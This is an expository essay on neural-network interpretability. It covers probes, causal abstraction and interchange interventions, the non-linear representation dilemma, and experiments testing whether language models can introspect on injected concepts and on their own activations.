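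The choice of reader is less arbitrary here because it comes from the network's own design. But someone still has to decide which component matters, and a component whose design would let it extract the information may not have learned the weights to do so. Pimentel and colleagues found that none of BERT's trained attention heads closely matched a syntax tree. The tree may be spread across heads that each track a few kinds of grammatical relation, or BERT may make little use of it. Probes can't distinguish these possibilities, because doing so requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output.

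## Whether the network uses the information

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network containing information that a probe can read perfectly but that never affects the output.

### An adder with a spare sum

The network takes three whole numbers from 0 to 9, called x, y and z, and outputs their total. Between input and output it has three units:

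unit 1 = x + y

unit 2 = x + y + z

unit 3 = z

output = 0 × unit 1 + 1 × unit 2 + 0 × unit 3.

For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe can find x + y by copying unit 1. If the inputs are random, unit 1 has 4.03 bits of mutual information with x + y, which is the maximum. It also shares 1.03 bits with the output, because both depend on x and y. But its output weight is zero, so deleting unit 1 would not change the output.

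Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. An interchange intervention replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity on another. Here, the probe result alone might suggest a two-step algorithm that adds x and y first and then adds z. Suppose the network is processing (1, 2, 3), and the replacement comes from (4, 5, 6). In the two-step algorithm, changing the first sum from 3 to 9 gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, replacing unit 1 leaves the output at 6 and replacing unit 2 makes it 15, so no unit plays the role of the first sum.

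This suggests a stricter definition of representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) adopts three criteria: a state must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Unit 1 meets the information criterion but not the use criterion. To meet the use criterion, a state must affect the output in the way that its supposed content predicts. Replacing unit 2 changes the output, but not to 12, so that effect doesn't count as use.

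The 2021 paper also applied the method to networks that classified how two sentences were logically related. A version of BERT got 88.5% of the test questions right, and an older type of network got 46.3%. Interchange interventions showed that BERT partly followed the step-by-step logic used to generate the correct answers, while the older network did not.

### Editing an Othello board

The best-known evidence that a network uses the information a probe recovers comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A probe could recover the contents of each square from the activations. When the researchers edited the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on that board.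 Editing unit 1 of the adder would not change the adder's output in a corresponding way.

Li and colleagues needed a non-linear probe. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe was enough if it looked for squares held by the player about to move, instead of squares held by black. A disc's colour is the exclusive-or of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to that player, and a linear probe can't compute an exclusive-or. The information had seemed non-linear only because Li and colleagues labelled the discs by colour.

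### Beliefs with a predicted shape

The Othello researchers knew that they were looking for a board. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, went further and predicted the geometric arrangement that they would find. (The lead author is the Adam Shai who asked about AlexNet.)

They trained small transformers on sequences from processes with hidden states. One process they use to explain the theory cycles through a 0, a 1 and a random bit. An observer who starts watching partway through doesn't know which of the three comes next, but can assign a probability to each and update the probabilities by Bayes' rule as symbols arrive. These probabilities are the observer's belief state.

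| Symbols seen | Next comes the fixed 0 / the fixed 1 / the random bit | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

All three belief states give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for the one after. Shai and colleagues expected networks to represent such states differently even though training rewards only next-symbol predictions, because the difference will affect later predictions. They admit that the argument is less direct for a transformer, which can look back at earlier symbols, than for a network that has to carry everything forward in memory.

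A belief about which of three hidden states a process is in can be plotted as a point in a triangle, with certainty at the corners. For a process called Mess3, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 and used linear regression to map its 64 final activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

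One control tested whether regression could draw a fractal from any 64 numbers. When the beliefs were shuffled among the inputs and the map was fitted again, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle. A map fitted to 20% of the data also did about as well on the other 80%. Finally, the fractal emerged gradually during training, which is the most important control here because even an untrained network can have complete information about the belief state.

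Another process produces two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched distances between the next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this arrangement, which appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers. The linear arrangement was not inevitable, since someone had already built a transformer by hand that solves the same task without one.

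These processes had only three to five hidden states, and belief states for natural language would have too many dimensions to fit in a network uncompressed. Shai and colleagues also said that they had not tested whether the network uses its belief states to update its beliefs. Their controls could not rule out that the fractal, like unit 1, was unused.

Later work has started to test this by intervening on the network's representations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studies transformers that track the beliefs of several interacting agents. It uses "belief patching" to replace the representation of one agent's belief with the one from a different sequence, then compares the network's new predictions with those that Bayes' rule gives for the substituted belief. It also blends the two beliefs in varying proportions, and concludes that the network has learned how predictions depend on beliefs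 rather than memorised particular cases.

*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) points out that a belief determines the odds of the next symbol, so an edit in such an experiment may work only because it changes a separate record of those odds. The paper therefore also reports edits to beliefs in directions that leave the next-symbol odds unchanged, like a switch between rows of the table above. It finds that these edits have a distinctive effect on the model's other representations. This is better evidence that the model uses the belief itself, but it doesn't show that the edits affect what the model writes.

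*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes the further requirement that, when researchers divide a network's activity into discrete states, those states follow the right transitions on sequences not used to find them. Chalmers likewise required the rock's states to lead to one another reliably.

### Causal abstraction

The interchange test is part of a general theory of when a complicated system carries out a simpler algorithm. In this theory, both are causal models, meaning sets of variables with a rule that sets each variable from the values of others. An intervention overrides a rule, for example by fixing a variable at 9. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions in the same way. H is a causal abstraction of L if

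τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every permitted intervention i, where Lᵢ is the network with that intervention and Run gives the resulting values of all the variables. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm. Dehghani's equation for implementation has the same form but covers only undisturbed running.

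In the strictest version, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of units. Networks usually spread information across many units, so researchers often allow an alignment map, φ, which redescribes the activations of a layer as an equal number of new coordinates, one-to-one. An interchange intervention then has four steps:

1. Convert the activations into the new coordinates with φ.
2. Replace the coordinates assigned to one variable with those from another input.
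3. Convert back with the inverse of φ.
4. Let the network finish, and compare its output with the algorithm's.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interventions in which the two outputs match. Researchers usually train φ to maximize it.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a success for this method in a network that had learned to detect whether two pairs of objects both matched or both differed. Researchers couldn't find groups of units that recorded whether each pair matched, but they found such records after rotating the coordinates of a layer. The network therefore appeared to compare the objects within each pair first and then compare the results, as psychologists had suggested that people do.

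However, allowing an alignment map changes the result for the adder. The new coordinates are a = unit 1 and b = unit 2 − unit 1, and unit 3 is unchanged. For (1, 2, 3), both a and b are 3. Replacing a with its value for (4, 5, 6) gives a = 9 and b = 3. Converting back gives unit 1 = 9 and unit 2 = 9 + 3 = 12, so the output is 12, which matches the two-step algorithm. The same works for every pair of inputs, so the accuracy is 100%.

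Unit 1 is still idle. The inverse of φ computed the sum 9 + 3 when it converted the coordinates back and rewrote unit 2. A rotation could not pass the test on every input, because the share q of unit 2 that lies in the replaced coordinates would have to satisfy 3q² − 3q + 1 = 0, which has no real solution. So whether the adder counts as adding in two steps depends on whether φ may be any invertible linear map or only a rotation.

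### Any algorithm for any network

With no limit on φ, the definition excludes hardly anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved this under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are.
2. No layer gives two inputs the same activations.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
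4. The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

Any algorithm that solves the task is then a causal abstraction of the network, for interventions that take their values from other inputs.

The proof constructs φ one layer at a time. It gives every pattern of activations new coordinates, so that no two patterns share a value on any coordinate. This is possible because the patterns are countable and the real numbers are not. Each coordinate alone then identifies the input, so a look-up table can map it to the value of any variable of any algorithm.

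An intervention mixes coordinates from different inputs, producing combinations that never occur when the network runs normally. The proof can use any definition of what these combinations stand for, so it matches each one to an unused pattern of activations that makes the network output the answer the algorithm would give.

The adder has 1,000 possible inputs, so replacing one coordinate can mix two different inputs in 999,000 ways. One of these takes the first sum, 9, from (4, 5, 6) and everything else from (1, 2, 3). The algorithm's answer is then 12, so the map sends this combination to activations in which unit 2 is 12. To set that value, whoever builds the map has to work out 9 + 3. By the same method, they could show that the adder first subtracts y from x and then adds 2y + z, or that it follows any other roundabout route to the total.

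Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps by training. Their network was over 99% accurate on the task with two pairs of objects. When the maps were rotations, the interchange accuracy for comparing the pairs fell sharply in the third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With a flexible non-linear map, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the comparison depended on the type of map. Their most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

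They then tested versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right continuation is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses a single inner variable to record whether the giver was named first or second, then outputs the other person.

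Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned this task. Yet non-linear maps scored 100% on models of every size when their weights were still random. The largest model learned the task about 3,000 steps into training, but an eight-layer map had nearly perfect interchange accuracy from the start. The theorem does not cover these random models, because they violate the fifth assumption. A network that can't choose between Juana and Kristi isn't running an algorithm for choosing between them, so the accuracy must have come largely from the map.

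### The rock and the network

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a stronger version of the argument that a rock computes everything. The theorem's proof uses much the same reasoning as that argument.

| | Putnam's rock | Sutter and colleagues' network |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states | The rock never repeats a state | The network never gives two inputs the same activations |
| Labels | Group states to fit the program's run | Read variables from coordinates with a look-up table |
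| Other inputs | Not covered | All covered |
| Changes to one part | Not covered | Covered, because the map gives each mixture a suitable output |
| What the object must do | Keep changing | Solve the task |

Chalmers answered Putnam by requiring that a physical system behave correctly for other inputs too, and that each component of the computation have its own physical region. The theorem satisfies versions of both requirements. Each variable has its own coordinate, but each coordinate also holds a complete record of the input.

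Requiring the map to be fixed in advance doesn't help either, because this map covers every input and mixture before anyone chooses one. Only Aaronson's objection remains, which is that the map itself performs the computation.

The theorem is weaker than Putnam's argument in one respect. It applies only to a network that already gets the sums right, so it doesn't make a rock count as an adder. For such a network, it removes any difference between two ways of adding. The results for random networks suggest that, in practice, a trained map can also do the addition itself.

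### Restricting the map

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem's conclusion. They are inclined to say that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map, however strange, makes the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Their reason is that such a map guarantees control, since anyone who has it can set a variable of the algorithm and get the corresponding output. They add that not every implementation in this minimal sense explains the network's behaviour. Their position is consistent, but the control is of little use to someone who must first work out 999,000 answers.

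They also say that the required interventions "could not even be learned" in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. That fits only one of the algorithms tested on the pairs of objects, the one that copies the first object, which scored about 50%. Sutter and colleagues attribute this failure to the limited capacity of their map. The maps for the Pythia models were perfectly learnable, so the difficulty of finding a map does little to rule out spurious ones.

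Most researchers instead require φ to be linear. This is reasonable because every unit begins by taking a weighted sum, so later units can read a linearly stored variable directly. Linear maps also gave more sensible results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, where their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but could not say formally why it should count in favour of linearity, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

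Not all networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols using a vector's direction for each symbol and its length for the symbol's position. They know of no such case in a pretrained large language model, but most searches assumed linearity and would probably have missed one.

Requiring linearity can also be too permissive, as it was for the adder. Sutter and colleagues mention a related warning from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that an edit may change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway instead of the variable it was meant to control. Others replied that such misleading results may come from how researchers evaluate the edits.

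A limit on complexity would exclude the theorem's look-up tables without requiring linearity. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies, and the same problem arises in choosing a probe. The limit would also not exclude the map for the adder, which needs only one subtraction.

Generalisation is easier to justify, because it tests whether the map predicts something its builder did not already know. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues trained their map on one set of names and tested it on another, the interchange accuracy was low. But their maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so the usual held-out test set isn't strict enough. The new inputs must differ in a way that matters to the algorithm, and someone has to decide which differences those are.

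Some evidence suggests that maps which pass stricter tests are informative. Geiger, Harding and Icard report a 2025 study in which Jing Huang and colleagues used only linear maps to locate variables. Those variables helped predict how a model would handle variations on a task, such as checking whether a price falls between two numbers when the currency changes from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

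The adder's subtraction map also generalises, since it works for integers of any size. To rule it out, we have to ask what would happen if the network learned something new. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want a good explanation to predict this. Suppose that further training enabled unit 1 to add Roman numerals and changed nothing else. A network that really added in two steps would use the new sum at once and give the right total, but the adder would not, because its output depends on unit 2, which still can't read Roman numerals. This seems the best reason to deny that the network uses unit 1's sum, and interchange interventions on the original network could not show it.

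The remaining criterion, that a state must be able to misrepresent, needs a similar judgement. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly, except that it treats one mismatched pair as the same. We would naturally say that it misrepresents that pair, but an algorithm with this exception written into it would fit the network better, and under that algorithm the network makes no error. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that misrepresentation seems to require preferring some abstractions to others that may be more accurate. They suggest two possible reasons for the preference. The simpler algorithm may predict more, or the larger system may treat the wrong answer as a mistake and tend to correct it.

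## Self-correspondence in rocks, computers and language models

Any variable has complete information about itself, because I(X;X) = H(X). The state of a whole W determines the state of any part R, so I(R;W) = H(R), which is the most information R can have about anything. Flint points out that these equations make a rock "a perfect map of itself", and they hold for every object, whatever it does.

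Flint contrasts the rock with a computer that images its own processor with an electron microscope and builds a circuit diagram. This computer is clearly learning about itself. But its mutual information with itself equals its entropy both before the microscope is switched on and after the diagram is finished, so by this measure it does no better than the rock.

A reader of Flint's post doubted the equation for parts and wholes, expecting a part that determines its surroundings to differ from one that is independent of them. They do differ, but I(R;W) doesn't measure the difference. Suppose a part and its surroundings, E, each hold one fair bit. I(R;W) is 1 bit whether the two bits are copies or independent. Comparing the part with only its surroundings gives an I(R;E) of 1 bit for copies and 0 for independent bits.

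### Splitting the computer in two

The same reader asked whether some part of the computer might accumulate knowledge about the rest. Suppose the circuit has four equally likely wirings (2 bits of entropy), and the computer copies the wiring into a two-bit register. The table gives the mutual information in bits for a register that starts blank and for one that starts with two random bits.

| Register at the start | Stage | Whole computer about itself | Register about the whole computer | Register about the circuit |
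|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Before copying | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blank | After copying | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Random | Before copying | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Random | After copying | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Only the last column tracks what the computer learns. If the register starts out random, the computer's information about itself falls while it draws the diagram, because overwriting the old bits moves 2 bits of entropy into the surroundings. Flint describes this quantity as constant, which is true only if the computer's entropy is constant. The register's information about the whole computer stays at 2 bits, but at first those bits are only about the register itself.

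If the wiring never varies, the register has no mutual information with it, however accurate the diagram is. The same is true of the calculator that only ever adds 2 and 3. Someone also has to choose where to divide the computer into parts.

### Crystals and layers

Dividing an object doesn't always help. Suppose a crystal grows from a seed in one of four equally likely orientations. The left half has 2 bits of information about the right half, as much as the register has about the circuit, but neither half is a diagram of the other. Here we could remove the correlation by conditioning on the orientation of the seed, which both halves share.

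That remedy fails when one part causes the other, as in a transformer. Each layer adds its results to a list of numbers called the residual stream and passes the sum to the next layer. A later layer therefore shares a lot of information with an earlier one, largely because the stream carries the earlier numbers forward.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how much of this information a model carries by default. They used OLMo 3, a language model with public versions from every stage of its training. While the 32-billion-parameter version processed nine numbered sentences, they added the same vector to its activations at every word of one sentence. The vector was four times as long as a typical activation vector. They then used a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Chance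 accuracy is 11.1%.

After 8.4 billion tokens of training (a token is a word or part of one), the probe was 98.3% accurate. If each sentence is equally likely to be the altered one, that accuracy requires at least 3.0 of the possible 3.17 bits of mutual information. When asked which sentence had been altered, the model did no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The model scored only 37.7%, however, when the researchers made the change at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

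The probe scored 37.2% even before any training. In a separate test on three networks with random weights and a stronger change, a probe still identified the altered sentence 21.5% of the time after 256 further tokens, compared with 10.9% with no change. Later activations can therefore carry a trace of changes to earlier ones even in an untrained network.

### What a self-report needs

To represent its own state, a network needs a report that, like the register, is separate from the state, varies with it, and is caused by it. In language models, the main alternative cause of a self-report is text. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer because it learned to in training, without examining its internals.

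Text outside a language model can also connect the model's report to its state. A model's temperature is a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that correctly inferred its own temperature, and accepts this as a minimal case of introspection. However, according to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), Song and colleagues found that such reports track the style of the text rather than the setting, and that a different model could infer the temperature equally well from the same text. We would expect this from the data-processing inequality if the temperature affects the report only through the text.

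Text in the prompt causes a similar problem. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, re-examined an experiment in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input did as well or better. In fact, no undisturbed network could pass a strict test of this kind. The input determines the activations, so

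I(report;state|input) = 0.

To get a figure above zero, researchers have to change the state while leaving the input alone.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection. A model's report about its internal state must be accurate, and it must be grounded, meaning that it would change if the state did. The state must influence the report internally, not through the model's earlier output. The model must also represent internally that it is in that state before reporting it. A model that researchers have stimulated to say "love" may fail this last criterion, because it may answer "I am thinking about love" only because the stimulation makes that word likely to come next.

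Singh and colleagues have a similar final condition, which they call second-order computation and compare to a program that can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory as well as use them. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get too large would be accurate and grounded, but they would not count it as self-monitoring. Their standard is stricter than the one Usher or Dretske sets for a state that represents a cat. On Dretske's later theory, a state that had acquired the function of indicating large activations would represent them.

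### Predicting its own answers

In an earlier study, *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested what models know about their own behaviour by asking questions such as what the second character of their answer to a given prompt would be. They trained two models on the same records of one model's behaviour, then compared how well each predicted that behaviour on new kinds of prompt. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour, GPT-4o scored 49.4% and Llama scored 36.6%. Extra training examples did not close the gap.

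The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, but gave it no examples of predictions about the new behaviour. GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

These predictions are separate from the behaviour, vary with it, and draw on something the other model lacked. But Binder and colleagues suspect that the model works out its answer internally and then reads off the second character. If so, part of the agreement is trivial self-correspondence, because the same weights do the same calculation twice. A calculator could "predict" its own display in the same way. Simulating the answer internally would also explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether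 Llama would give in to prompts such as "Are you sure?", scoring 74.5% against GPT-4o's 76.5%.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that a model may predict itself better than another model predicts it simply because the two models differ. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in certain ways. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but it is neither universal nor reliable.

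### Planted concepts

To test reports about an internal state, researchers need to know what the state is. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, solved this by planting one:

1. Record a model's activations when someone asks it about bread, for example, and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a vector for "bread".
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
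3. Add the vector at one layer and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Count a success only if the model says yes, names the concept, and reports the injection before it mentions the word.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought. Injections also did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. The successes are accurate and grounded, and step 4 makes them internal because the model's output had not yet revealed the concept. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments do not directly demonstrate the final criterion.

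A second experiment tested whether a model uses its earlier states even when no one asks it to introspect. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's side of a conversation. When asked about the word, the model usually called it an accident. But when the researchers also added the "bread" vector to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intended. The conversation was the same both times, so the difference came from the activations.

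Other researchers have since repeated the detection test on models with public weights. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) used 821 concepts. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed the vector before asking the question, so the model could detect it only from what remained in its stored activations. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the circuit responsible for detection. The last column of the table gives the mutual information between a yes-or-no answer and the presence of an injection, calculated from the two rates assuming that half the trials have an injection.

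| Model | "Yes" with an injection | "Yes" without one | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20% | 0% | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% | 0% | 0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, best layer (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% | 0% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, helpful prompt (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 39.9% | 0.8% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before assistant training (Macar and colleagues) | About 40% | 42.3% | 0.00 |
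| Gemma 3 27B, after assistant training (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% | 0.06 |
| The same model with refusals suppressed (Macar and colleagues) | 63.8% | 7.3% | 0.28 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, the figure for Claude counts only answers that also named the concept, and Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent answers. Their zeros come from only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, and a true rate of almost 10% could still produce 0 out of 30.

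Mutual information is correctly near zero for the untrained assistant, which said yes about as often without an injection as with one. But it would be above zero for a model that injections made more likely to say yes to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found that this bias explained all of the apparent detection in a small Llama model. The bias can't explain why the same model could identify which of ten sentences had been altered with up to 88% accuracy, although only for changes in early layers.

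Control questions can expose a bias toward answering yes. At one of the best settings for detection, Qwen3-235B also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Lederman and Mahowald still think the detection is real at such settings, because the model answered yes more often when asked about its own thoughts.

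Mutual information also stays the same if every answer is reversed. In one of Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' tests, a document about introspection reduced a Llama model's accuracy to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The model's reports still carried information, because reversing them would have made them right 62.1% of the time.

### Noticing a change without knowing what changed

The models in Lederman and Mahowald's tests were much better at detecting an injection than at naming the injected concept. Qwen named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever the researchers had injected. Some of the correct answers may not be introspective, since injecting a vector for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread".

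*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi et al., 2026) tested changes that have no content to name, either switching off activations at random or adding random noise to them. Models said yes at most 12.6% of the time when undisturbed, and most said yes at least 95.9% of the time at the highest noise level.

Macar and colleagues found a mechanism in Gemma for detecting injected vectors. By default, certain "gate" features in the later layers promote the answer "no". Injected vectors activate features in earlier layers, which suppress the gates. Different concepts activate different early features, but these act on a common set of gates. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms.

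Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected one of nine concepts into a model, asked it to pick the concept from a list, and measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the model's choice. This was 0.61 bit under a plain prompt and 1.05 bits when the prompt explained how a model might access its earlier states. The best of 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits, out of a possible 3.17. As they say, generic noise could not produce this. But the researchers got the 1.66 bits by reading layer 62 of 64 themselves, and the signal weakened before the final output, so the figure describes what the layer contained more than what the model reported. Lederman and Mahowald also object that the method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from being pushed towards it.

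Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting injections specifically or anything unusual. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected into its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the answer options included prompt manipulation, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

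This undermines the claim that the models recognise injections as such, but it doesn't show that they fail to monitor themselves, just as a smoke alarm that also responds to steam is still responding to the air. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine monitor could represent its states without knowing where they came from. They want evidence of a separate second-order process inside the network, and they regard the work on Gemma's circuit as a first step. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) goes further. Changing internal components altered whether a model reported an intervention and which position it named, and the paper interprets these results as a functional kind of metacognition. Both studies show that internal components control the report, but neither rules out a sophisticated version of the rule that responds to large activations.

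### Reports that bypass the state

An injection can also produce a correct report that doesn't depend on the state in question. Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* that a test must use an intervention that could plausibly produce an accurate report only through that state.

Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, came close to this with something much simpler than a concept. They trained language models to report the activation of a single artificial neuron, whose true value they could read and overwrite. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the neuron's natural values on new text. But when the researchers overwrote the value, the reports often did not change to match, especially for neurons in late layers. The models had learned to estimate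 the value from other activations that normally vary with it. On ordinary text, such a report has high mutual information with the neuron but does not causally depend on it.

They then included overwritten values in the training, after which the reports followed the neuron in most cases and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. Tang and colleagues require a model to pass both tests, because a model that tracks only natural values may be bypassing the neuron, and one that tracks only overwritten values may be detecting anomalies.

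The retrained models meet the first three conditions more clearly than any model with planted concepts. Their reports are separate from the neuron, vary with its natural value, and change when someone alters that value. However, the ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of the training, so each model had learned to read particular neurons rather than to examine itself in general. Tang and colleagues do not claim that the model represents the neuron's value as a fact about itself.
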